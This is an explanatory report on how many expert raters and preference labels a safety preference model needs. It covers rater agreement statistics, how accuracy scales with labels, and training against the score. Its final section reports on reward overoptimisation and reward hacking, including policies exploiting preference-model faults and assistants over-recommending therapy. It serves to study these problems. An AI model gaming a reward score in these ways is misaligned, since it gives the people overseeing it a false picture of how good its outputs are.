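# How many expert raters and preference labels a safety preference model needs

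## What is counted: labels, raters and reliability

A preference model is a language model trained to give a response a single score, which is higher when people would judge the response better or safer. It learns from comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for turning a raw language model into an assistant, developers adjust the assistant until its responses earn higher scores. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the score a proxy for human judgment. Training needs far more judgments than people could give one by one.

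Most people can tell a clear answer from a muddled one, but judging whether a reply to someone who may be suicidal is safe takes a psychiatrist or a crisis clinician, who are scarce and expensive. So developers want to know how many comparisons they need, and from how many experts, before they can rely on the preference model's score. The answer depends on what they count and on what they mean by "rely".

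### One comparison, from prompt to training step

A single preference label consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. For example, a user writes that he has not slept for days, that his family would be better off without him and that he wants to stop his medication. The developer generates two responses with a model. Response A asks him directly whether he is thinking of killing himself and gives the number of a crisis line. Response B offers advice on sleep. A psychiatrist reads both and marks A as safer, which produces one label. The interface may let her record how much safer on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the rating to a binary choice before training.

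"Chosen" means only that the psychiatrist preferred that response to the alternative shown. If both responses were dangerous, the psychiatrist would still have to pick the less dangerous one, and it would get the same label.

To get from labels to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two connect. The most common, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring A a logistic function of the difference between the scores r(A) and r(B):

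P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the chance that A is preferred is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. A gap of 2 points gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training then minimises a loss, averaged over all the labels:

loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

When the gap is 1, the psychiatrist's choice of A adds 0.31 to the loss; a choice of B would have added 1.31. Each training step adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, and the size of the push on the gap equals the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. A label for A therefore widens the gap with a push of 0.27, and a label for B narrows it with a push of 0.73. These pushes balance when 73% of the labels on similar comparisons favour A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic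 regression on score differences.

A preference model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. No particular score therefore marks the border between safe and unsafe, and a developer who wants one needs other evidence to set it.

The formula also rests on assumptions that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as often violated: preferences are transitive, a single score captures them, only the gap between the two responses' scores matters, and labels are independent of each other and of who gave them. The last assumption matters most here because the formula includes the prompt and both responses but not the rater.

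### Three budgets

When a project reports "6,000 labels", readers also need to know how many of those labels train the model, how many are kept out of training to test it, and how many people produced them. The rest of this report uses N for the number of items, k for the number of ratings on each item, and R for the total number of raters. The number of labels is N × k, regardless of R.

Headline figures tend to cover only the training labels. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how Google used fewer than 500 expert-labelled examples to train safety classifiers to recognise bad advertisements. These classifiers label single items as violating a policy or not. Experts labelled about 400 training examples and a further 250 test examples for the easier of the two tasks, and about 250 and 150 for the harder one, so more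 than a third of the expert-labelled examples were used for testing. Pairs of experts rated the examples (k = 2). Krause and Chang do not report R.

The number of raters, R, is easy to leave out because it doesn't affect the size of the dataset. For example, 6,000 labels could come from 3 clinicians who give 2,000 each or from 60 who give 100 each. Suppose one clinician rates any mention of a medication dose as unsafe. In the group of 3, she supplies a third of the labels, and the model will learn much of her habit as if it were a fact about safety. In the group of 60, her habit can affect only her 100 labels.

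Suppose, as an invented but plausible example, that clinicians vary in how often they prefer the more cautious response, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average of three randomly drawn clinicians will then typically miss the profession's average by about 6 points (10/√3), and the average of sixty by about 1.3 points (10/√60). Having only 6,000 labels adds an error of about 0.6 points in both cases. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same three clinicians would reduce that error to about 0.2 points but leave the 6-point error unchanged.

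Sixty raters are not better than three for every purpose. A developer can learn a lot about the habits of someone who has given 2,000 labels, and can train three people to a common standard more easily than sixty. Sixty clinicians from one hospital may also share that hospital's habits. The developer can measure agreement between raters if three people all judge the same 2,000 items (N = 2,000, k = 3), but not if sixty people each judge 100 items that nobody else sees (N = 6,000, k = 1), although the second design covers more situations and points of view.

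### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure, percent agreement, is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It does not correct for agreement by chance, which is very common when one label is used much more often than the other. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe two raters who each assign one category 95% of the time and the other 5%. If they labelled at random in these proportions, they would agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse than chance.

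Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p for the observed agreement and c for the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each label,

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Safety data put the correction under strain, because harmful items are rare. Here two raters judge 1,000 responses:

| | Rater 2: harmful | Rater 2: safe | Total |
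|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: harmful | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Rater 1: safe | 25 | 940 | 965 |
| Total | 35 | 965 | 1,000 |

The two raters agree on 950 responses, or 95%. Chance agreement is 0.035 × 0.035 + 0.965 × 0.965 = 0.932, so kappa is (0.950 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932), or 0.26 using unrounded values. The low kappa reflects a real problem, since the raters agreed on only 10 of the 60 responses that at least one of them called harmful. A third rater who marked every response safe without reading it would agree with Rater 1 on 96.5% of responses, more than Rater 2 does, but with a kappa of zero.

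Had half of the responses been harmful, the same 95% agreement could have gone with a kappa of 0.90. Bland, in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, gives a formula for this dependence under a simple model in which every rater is right with the same probability. Put 95% into it, and kappa is 0.81 when half of the items are harmful and 0.14 when 1% are. The raters are equally skilled in both cases. A kappa therefore belongs to a particular mix of items, and a figure from a sample that someone has enriched with harmful cases will not carry over to ordinary traffic. The experts of Krause and Chang reached kappas of about 0.8 on sets with some 40% violating advertisements, while fewer than 1% of the advertisements in live traffic are clickbait, one of the types at issue. (Those sets also held unusually confusing examples, which would tend to pull kappa the other way.)

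Such gaps between percent agreement and kappa are common. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters agreed 97% of the time on one item, with a kappa of 0.027. McHugh discusses a laboratory study with 94.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.555, and advises researchers to report both numbers. For rare harms, the plain count (10 out of 60 in the table above) is also worth reporting.

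Rare categories are largely not a problem for comparisons. If the developer shuffles which response appears first, "first is safer" and "second is safer" each occur about half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa equals twice the agreement rate, minus 1. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites agreement of 73% and 76% in two well-known projects with general rather than safety labels. The corresponding kappas would be about 0.46 and 0.52.

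Kappa in its original form handles two raters and unordered categories. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters, ordered scales and missing ratings, which suits a project where sixty people each see a different slice of the data, provided that the slices overlap. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

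For the table above, alpha is 1 − 0.050/0.0676, again 0.26. Its advantage is on graded scales, where it can count a small difference between ratings as less than a full disagreement. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007), five people rated 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale, with about a fifth of the ratings missing. Alpha was 0.76 with the order of the points taken into account and 0.48 without it.

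For numerical ratings, such as a risk score from 0 to 10, researchers mostly use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) gives a small example in which the true values have a variance of 9.6 and the errors have a variance of 12.8, so the reliability is 9.6/22.4, or 0.43. The ICC has ten forms, and two of the choices between them matter for counting raters. The first is between the reliability of a single rater and that of the mean of k raters, which is generally higher. The second is whether to treat the raters as a random sample of their profession or as the only raters of interest. The calculation is the same either way, but the researcher can extend the result to other clinicians only if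 the raters are a random sample.

The usual thresholds are these:

| Measure | Customary reading |
|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa, lenient (Landis and Koch) | 0.21–0.40 fair; 0.41–0.60 moderate; 0.61–0.80 substantial; above 0.80 almost perfect |
| Cohen's kappa, strict (McHugh) | below 0.60 inadequate |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.800 or more; 0.667 the lowest limit, for tentative conclusions |
| ICC (Koo and Li) | below 0.5 poor; 0.5–0.75 moderate; 0.75–0.9 good; above 0.9 excellent |

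The thresholds for interpreting agreement coefficients are conventions. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* points out that Landis and Koch called their own bands arbitrary, and the limits for alpha that Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes from Krippendorff are also customary. A high value doesn't prove the raters right, because, as Artstein and Poesio observe, two witnesses can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

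### What "reliably" can mean

Developers most often mean accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is how often the preference model gives the higher score to the response the rater chose. This is the cheapest property to test. At 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points with 400 test labels and 2 points with 1,600. Public training sets range from about 10,000 labels to several hundred thousand.

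A preference model can be accurate but poorly calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, when the model predicts a preference with 73% confidence, raters choose that response 73% of the time. Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the training labels in four public datasets. On one of them, UltraFeedback, the preference models kept 93–95% of their accuracy while their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. Calibration improved in one measurement, with the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and actual hit rate) falling from 0.183 to 0.086. Checking calibration also takes more test labels than measuring accuracy, because the developer has to check each confidence band separately. Ten bands with 400 labels each require 4,000 labels.

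In suicide risk, the main concern is the rare severe case. If 1% of conversations involve one, a random test set of 400 holds about four, and a model that failed on all of them could still score 99%. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 severe cases with no misses. Finding that many by random sampling would take about 30,000 conversations, so in practice testers have to search for severe cases deliberately.

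These tests do not cover what happens once a developer trains an assistant against the score. The assistant's responses move away from the ones that raters compared and towards whatever scores well, including responses that score higher than they should. Lambert reports a working assumption in the field that preference labels are best collected on the output of the current family of models. If that assumption holds, the relevant count is the number of new labels on the current models' responses, and a large stock of old labels is a poor substitute.

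Reliability can also mean that a different set of experts would have produced much the same model. Hayes and Krippendorff treat this as the purpose of measuring reliability, because the data should be exchangeable with data from other observers. More labels from the same people cannot establish this. A developer with sixty raters can divide them into two groups of thirty, train a preference model on each group's labels and measure how often the two models choose differently on the same test items. With three raters, the most even split is two and one, so any difference between the models may only reflect how one rater differs from the other two.

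## How accuracy grows with the number of labels

Preference labels are only a small part of what a preference model learns from. Developers start with a language model pretrained on an enormous amount of text, probably including crisis-line guidance, clinical handbooks and forum posts by people in distress. They replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single score, and then train it on the labels. Before this training, the model can already distinguish a reply that asks about suicidal thoughts from one that offers sleep advice. It still has to learn from the labels which reply clinicians prefer, and how much that difference matters compared with others.

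*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives an idea of how much the base model contributes to accuracy. OpenAI trained preference models on people's comparisons of Reddit post summaries, then tested them on pairs of summaries in which one version reversed people's roles, so that the husband forgave the wife, for example, instead of the other way round. A model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the correct version higher 92.9% of the time, and one with 6.7 billion did so 97.2% of the time. The ability to follow who did what to whom presumably comes from pretraining, which would explain why the larger model did better.

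### The square-root law

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work out how the number of labels matters in a simplified preference model. They freeze the pretrained network, remove its last layer and treat the output as a list of d numbers, called features, that describe a response to a prompt. The score is a weighted sum of these features:

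r = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ_dφ_d

The features φ come from pretraining, so the labels only have to determine the weights θ. One feature might rise when a response mentions a crisis line and another when it sounds warm, although real features are seldom so tidy. Suppose raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with some true set of weights. Minimising the usual loss on n labels then gives weights whose error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

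C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

where C is a constant that does not depend on n. For a 95% guarantee the log term is only 3, so when d is large the error shrinks roughly as √(d/n). Halving the error takes four times as many labels. Halving d helps as much as doubling n, and a good pretrained model keeps d small.

With 5,000 labels, √(d/n) would be about 1,200 if a developer had to estimate all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter network from scratch, and the bound would guarantee nothing. A network of that size typically represents a response with about 4,096 features, and setting d to that number lowers the value to 0.9. If only 50 combinations of those features mattered, the value would be 0.1. Reaching 0.1 with all 4,096 features would take about 410,000 labels. These values are not error rates, because C is unknown, but the ratios between them are meaningful.

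So freezing the network isn't enough to explain why a few thousand labels work. The number of directions the labels have to determine, often called the effective d, must also be far smaller than the number of features. This is plausible, because features tend to be correlated and raters in one domain care about a limited number of things. But a developer can't tell the effective d from the model in advance. The theorem also assumes frozen features, while developers usually retrain the whole network, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem is therefore a better guide to how error shrinks with more labels than to how many labels a particular project needs.

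Some projects ask a rater to rank four responses and then split the ranking into six pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, and in Zhu and colleagues' bound n is the number of rankings, so a dataset of "60,000 comparisons" may have an n of only 10,000. With enough data, splitting the rankings and fitting them whole both lead to the right weights, but fitting them whole uses more of the information.

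Errors in the model's scores don't always reduce its accuracy. If the true gap between two responses is 3 points and the model's estimate is off by 1, the model still picks the right one. An error of that size changes the model's choice only when the two responses are nearly tied. Raters split almost evenly on such pairs, so the change lowers measured accuracy only slightly. Under the theorem's assumptions, the shortfall between accuracy and its limit should therefore roughly halve each time the number of labels doubles. In the measured curves, accuracy improves much more slowly.

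### What the comparisons have to cover

Zhu and colleagues' bound weights the error in each direction by how much the compared responses differed in that direction, so it allows an error of any size where they never differed. If every response that the clinicians compared included a crisis-line number, even 500,000 labels would contain no information about how much clinicians value including one. Accuracy on held-out comparisons of the same kind would not reveal this gap.

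The gap becomes a problem when an assistant picks whichever response scores highest. If a kind of reply appears in only one comparison and happens to win, the best fit to the data gives it a very high score, because no other label contradicts it. The assistant then chooses it every time, and more labels on other kinds of reply do not correct this. Zhu and colleagues prove that in some cases an assistant that picks the top score falls short of the best response by at least 0.1 on average, however large n is.

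Their remedy, called pessimism, is to lower the score of any response that has few similar examples in the data. The shortfall then shrinks as √(d/n) again, provided the data meet a coverage condition. Roughly, the comparisons have to vary in the directions that set the best responses apart. They don't have to cover every bad response, because pessimism steers the assistant away from unfamiliar ones. For a suicide-risk assistant, some comparisons must therefore include the careful, specific replies the developer wants. A dataset that only compares bad replies with worse ones would not meet the condition, however large it is.

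### Preference model pretraining

A model that has read a lot of text still has no practice in turning a judgment into a score. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had the idea of giving it that practice on free public data before using expensive labels. They called the extra stage preference model pretraining. It goes as follows:

1. Train an ordinary language model. Theirs had up to 52 billion parameters and trained on 400 billion tokens (pieces of words).
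2. Collect millions of pairs from websites where people have already left signs of what they prefer: answers on Stack Exchange, comments on Reddit, and Wikipedia passages before and after an editor reverted suspected vandalism.
3. Turn each pair into two simpler comparisons by putting the word "good" or "bad" in front of the texts. The better text should score higher with "good" in front of it than with "bad", and the worse text should score higher with "bad".
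4. Train the model on these comparisons with the usual preference loss, while also training it to predict the words of the better texts.
5. Fine-tune the result on the small dataset that the developer actually cares about.

The third step improved accuracy even though the original pairs already contain a preference. Askell and colleagues found that, compared with training on the original pairs, the "good" and "bad" version raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points after fine-tuning on 500 pairs and by about 2 points after 5,000. Their explanation is that a model trained directly on the original pairs learns a detailed ranking of what, for example, Reddit users like, and fine-tuning then has to undo much of that ranking before it can teach a new one.

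Those figures compare two ways of doing the extra stage. Compared with having no extra stage, models above about a billion parameters showed a large average gain with 500 pairs across seven test tasks (choosing between summaries, picking the plausible continuation of a text, and five sets of ethical judgments). Smaller models did not appear to benefit. The large models gained less with 5,000 pairs, and most of the improvement in efficiency was below about 10,000 pairs. We would expect this pattern from the square-root law, because if the extra stage leaves fewer directions to learn, it helps most when there are few labels.

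None of the seven tasks involved clinicians or crisis conversations. But training to judge Stack Exchange answers also helped with ethics questions, which have little in common with them. A team with 500 expert labels therefore has a good reason to start from a model already trained to judge something else.

### The measured curves

The first large-scale learning curves came from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which trained preference models with between 160 million and 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the labels raised accuracy by about 1.1 points, so an eightfold increase raised it by a little over 3 points. Doubling the size of the model raised it by 1.8 points.

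Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fitted a formula to their results. Crowdworkers at Anthropic had held open-ended conversations with models and chosen the more helpful of two replies at each turn. For these helpfulness comparisons,

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. The base of the logarithm isn't given alongside the formula, but other formulas in the same work use natural logs. They also give a slope of 1.04 points per doubling of D, close to the figure for summaries, whereas base 10 would give 0.45.

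Cutting the labels by 94%, from 80,000 to 5,000, lowers accuracy by 4.2 points (0.015 × ln 16). For a model with 52 billion parameters, accuracy drops from 71.5% to 67.4%, which means about 15% more errors. Making up the loss with a larger base model would take one about 380 times the size. Average accuracy doesn't show how many of the extra errors fall on severe cases.

The formula is much less useful outside the range of the data behind it. By the formula, a model of 100 billion parameters would need 13 billion labels to reach 90% accuracy. No project could collect that many, and part of the remaining error comes from disagreement between raters, which more labels of the same kind can't remove. For a model of 13 billion parameters and 100 labels, the formula gives 61%. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) reports only 53.4% for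 a model of that size trained on 100 comparisons of summaries, where guessing would give 50%. The task was different, though, and Bai and colleagues, unlike Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, had first put all their models through preference model pretraining.

The accuracy of Scheurer and colleagues' model rose quickly with more labels, to 67.2% at 1,000 and 73.4% at 5,000. It gained about 4 points per doubling up to 1,000 labels and 2.7 per doubling from there to 5,000. The older project, which used posts from the same Reddit collection, gained 1.1 points per doubling from 8,000 labels upwards. The first few thousand labels therefore seem to add several times as much accuracy as later ones, but the evidence for where the gains slow down is thin. Each of Scheurer and colleagues' figures has a standard error of about 2 points, and on a second, smaller test set, going from 1,000 to 5,000 labels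 added only 1 point.

Slopes also differ a lot between tasks:

| Comparisons | Points gained per doubling of labels | Points gained per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Helpfulness of a general assistant | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Answers from a model that searches the web | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset | 2.4–4.7 | not reported |

The last row comes from Shen and colleagues, who trained models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets. On average, accuracy rose most steeply with added labels on the safety dataset. On all four datasets, the largest models gained least from doubling the number of labels. If that pattern holds for still larger models, a developer who starts with a strong base model will probably see accuracy level off with fewer labels than in these results, and at a higher level.

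Researchers have not found a point at which more labels stop improving accuracy on comparisons similar to the training data. Shen and colleagues cite Meta's work on its language model Llama 2, which was still improving with 2.9 million comparisons. This slow, steady gain does not fit the theorem, under which the shortfall should vanish quickly. The most likely explanation is that the effective d is not fixed. A larger dataset brings in rarer topics and finer distinctions, so there is more to learn and additional labels keep helping a little. A narrow clinical domain has fewer of these than general conversation, so the gains may end sooner, but that is a guess until someone measures how accuracy grows with labels in such a domain.

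### Why harmlessness labels gave a less regular curve

Bai and colleagues fitted their formula only to helpfulness comparisons. Their main dataset had 96,000 of these and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Accuracy followed a steadier trend when they trained on one kind of comparison than when they mixed the two, and it was most predictable for helpfulness alone. They attributed this to the harmlessness data coming from a distinct distribution.

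Their data collection method makes that easy to believe. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two at each turn. The conversation continued from that reply, so it tended to get worse, while helpfulness conversations tended to get better. Many harmlessness labels therefore came from comparing two replies that no developer would want. Bai and colleagues observe that they rarely collected examples of a model dealing well with a harmful request, and they advise others to let conversations move in the better direction. In Zhu and colleagues' terms, the data covered the best responses poorly.

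A preference model trained mainly on one of the two kinds of label also did much worse than chance on the other. This can happen because a detailed, obliging answer is usually better for an ordinary request and worse for a dangerous one. Until a model learns to tell the two kinds of request apart, an extra label of one kind can lower its accuracy on the other. The count D alone then can't predict accuracy, because accuracy also depends on the mix of labels.

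When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight in the loss, larger models lost less accuracy on helpfulness. The error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% for their smallest model, with 13 million parameters, and by only 1.5% for the one with 52 billion. Giving harmlessness comparisons two or three times their normal weight improved the average accuracy over helpfulness and harmlessness. A team with a small set of expert labels and a large pool of ordinary ones could use similar weighting, since the pool would dominate if the two were combined without it.

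### Five thousand matched labels against ninety thousand others

Everything so far assumes that the training labels resemble the cases on which the model will be judged. Scheurer and colleagues measured what happens when they don't. They had collected 5,000 comparisons of their own, and they also had access to 90,000 from the earlier OpenAI project. Both sets concerned summaries of Reddit posts from the same collection. But different models had written the summaries, and different people had compared them under different instructions. Scheurer and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on each set and tested it on both:

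| Training labels | Accuracy on the new comparisons | Accuracy on the OpenAI comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 new | 73.4% | 61.9% |
| 90,000 from OpenAI | 68.6% | 69.3% |

Each model was more accurate on test data from the same source as its training labels. On the first source's data, the model trained on 5,000 matched labels scored almost 5 points higher than the model trained on eighteen times as many labels from elsewhere. That gap is uncertain because it rests on 500 test comparisons, and the two models were nearly level on a smaller set of 200. On the other source's data, the model with more labels led by more than 7 points, and standard errors of only 0.2 put that lead beyond doubt. At the 1.1 points per doubling measured on summaries, eighteen times as many labels should have added more than 4 points, but the mismatch cancelled the whole gain on the first source's data.

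Using fewer comparisons also saved a lot of work. Scheurer and colleagues' raters took about a minute per comparison. At that rate, 5,000 comparisons take about 85 hours and 90,000 take more than 1,500 hours.

Matching the topic of the labels may matter less than matching the writers, raters and instructions. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* tested its 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained only on Reddit summaries, on summaries of news articles. The model agreed with the labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). The change of topic seems to have lowered accuracy little there, whereas changing the summary writers, raters and instructions within a single topic lowered it a great deal. A developer who wants matched labels for a crisis assistant should therefore collect them on that assistant's own replies, from the kind of expert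 whose judgment counts, under the guidelines that will apply in use. Transcripts from another source are a weaker substitute, even if they are also about suicide.

Shen and colleagues found a similar effect with safety data. They tested preference models on RewardBench, a public test that covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored highest on the safety part at every training size. They report that training on 10,000 comparisons from this dataset gave better results than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, the public release of Bai and colleagues' data. Adding more labels often left the RewardBench score unchanged and sometimes lowered it, even where the extra labels raised accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same dataset.

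By Bai and colleagues' count, the 140,000 labels include 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, over four times as many as the 10,000 labels that outperformed the full set. The result is therefore not quite a case of relevant labels beating general ones, as people sometimes describe it. The difference must lie in what the labels compared. The safety part of RewardBench tests whether a model prefers a refusal to compliance with an unsafe request, as Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) explain in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Many of the harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF instead compare two replies from a conversation that had already gone wrong. Both tasks concern safety, but training on these comparisons prepares a model poorly for the RewardBench test.

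### Small, carefully made datasets on newer models

The curves for summaries and helpfulness date from 2020 to 2022, and pretrained models have improved enormously since. Wang and colleagues show what a small dataset can do with a later base. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024, on 6,766 comparisons of general-purpose responses and tested it on RewardBench:

| RewardBench score | Before training | Plain Bradley–Terry training | Best version |
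|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 84.0 | 91.5 | 94.1 |
| Safety | 82.8 | 90.5 | 95.1 |
| Difficult chat | 70.2 | 80.3 | 85.7 |
| Ordinary chat | 97.2 | 97.5 | 97.5 |

The best version ranked first among more than 140 preference models in a public ranking on 1 October 2024. The base model already achieved much of that score before training. Training could add almost nothing on ordinary chat, but the labels helped on the harder categories. The easiest way to save on labels with a strong base model is therefore to skip comparisons it already gets right.

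Data quality mattered as well as the base model. Wang and colleagues note that models built on the slightly older Llama-3-70B scored 60% or less on difficult chat when trained on HH-RLHF or two other public datasets. The same base model scored above 80% when trained on HelpSteer2, the carefully built predecessor of their own dataset.

The training set had only 6,766 pairs after filtering (N), but three to five people judged nearly every pair, so it rests on about 20,000 to 34,000 individual judgments (N × k). Wang and colleagues had also discarded the 10% of pairs on which raters disagreed most, and a further 22% on which the average judgment was close to a tie. Anyone who relies on this result to plan for 7,000 expert labels with one rating each is planning a much smaller study.

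Wang and colleagues also used the strength of each preference. Raters had marked whether the better response was slightly better, better or much better, and the team multiplied the loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3 to match, so a strong preference counted as if it appeared several times in the data. This raised the overall score from 91.5 to 92.7 and the safety score from 90.5 to 93.2 without extra comparisons. The overall score reached 94.1 when they started from a model that had first learned to predict helpfulness ratings and then extrapolated the trained weights. Developers who reduce graded judgments to a binary choice discard information they could use when experts are scarce.

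Wang and colleagues found that the "Instruct" version of Llama, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, was a better starting point than the raw pretrained model. That training had served in effect as part of preference model pretraining. The advantage may depend on the model, since Shen and colleagues cite earlier OpenAI work in which raw and instruction-trained versions of a 6-billion-parameter model gave preference models of similar quality.

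Wang and colleagues trained on one size of dataset, so their result doesn't show whether 3,000 pairs would have been enough or 30,000 would have helped. Shen and colleagues recommend that publishers of preference datasets also report how much better a model does when trained on the full dataset than on 10–25% of it. A developer can make this comparison while still collecting labels, by training models on a quarter, half and all of the expert labels so far and testing each on the same held-out expert labels.

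Comparing a model trained on half of the labels with one trained on all of them gives an estimate whose precision depends on the size of the test set. Suppose the two models choose differently on 10% of the test items. With 400 test labels, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their accuracies is about 3 points. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 3,800 test labels. A clinical project with a few hundred test labels can therefore tell whether it is still on the steep early part of the curve, where doubling the training labels adds 3 or 4 points, but not whether another doubling would add one more point. Finding that out could take more expert labels for testing than the project used for training.

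## Labels needed when a system is trained against the score

A preference model with enough labels for good test accuracy may need more once a developer trains an assistant (called the policy) against its score, because the assistant's replies then drift away from those the raters compared.

Suppose a preference model agrees with clinicians on 95% of test comparisons but badly overrates replies that repeat the crisis-line number in every paragraph. If the test set contains almost no such replies, the fault hardly affects accuracy. But after enough training against the model's score, the policy may write little else. Overoptimisation is the point at which raising the score further no longer improves the qualities people wanted, or makes them worse.

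In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI optimised policies against one preference model to varying degrees and asked labellers to judge their summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually higher scores went with summaries that people liked less. Bai and colleagues ran into the same problem in safety training. Many of their early assistants recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure, and the researchers attributed this to over-optimising for harmlessness.

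*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) explains how errors produce this pattern. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, the highest-scoring reply tends to have both high quality and noise that raises its score. When quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. Such noise makes gains smaller than they look, but it can't make replies worse. Replies get worse only if the preference model is wrong in a consistent direction outside its training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, the model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

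A preference model's test accuracy only partly predicts the quality of a policy optimised against it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten preference models, each on labels with a different share reversed. They treated each model in turn as the true standard and used it to judge policies optimised against the other nine. The rank correlation between a preference model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 when the policy only picked the best-scoring of several replies, and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Under reinforcement learning, the most informative test pairs compared a very good reply with a middling one, so a test set made up of bad replies and worse ones would be a poor guide to policy quality.

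Recent preference models still have exploitable faults. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public models on pairs containing a good response and a response altered to exploit the score. The models preferred the good response in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of alteration.

### Measuring how far the policy has moved

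The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the model it started as. For each reply the policy now writes, take the logarithm of how many times more likely that reply has become, then average:

KL = average of log(probability now / probability at the start)

An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero. Suppose 10% of the starting model's replies to some prompt include a question about suicidal thoughts, 90% of the trained policy's replies do, and nothing else changes. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.9), or 1.76 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

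KL divergence is easiest to calculate for best-of-n sampling, in which the developer generates n replies without changing the model's weights and keeps the one with the highest score. The divergence is then log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for 16 replies and 5.9 for 1,000. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. Bai and colleagues treat anything below 100 nats as typical for most of a reinforcement learning run.

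### The 2022 experiments

Tracking overoptimisation with human raters requires new judgments at every stage of training. To avoid the expense, Gao and colleagues used a preference model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, always choosing the response it scored higher. They then trained smaller "proxy" preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

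As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, with d the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

gold score = αd − βd²

where α and β are constants for a given proxy. The peak comes at d = α/2β. Halving β doubles the height of the peak and quadruples the divergence at which it occurs. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More labels also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but α and β changed less regularly with the number of labels, so this work gave no formula for dataset size.

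It did report a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, below which proxies of every size had a loss close to chance and the policies optimised against them gained little. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't.

The 2,000 figure is a poor minimum for projects today. The proxies were GPT-3 models, and larger proxies did not reach the threshold with fewer labels. Gao and colleagues note that this contradicted other findings inside OpenAI and might be an artefact. Scheurer and colleagues' newer model was already well above chance with 1,000 labels.

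Developers can also skip the preference model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, but overoptimization still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods.

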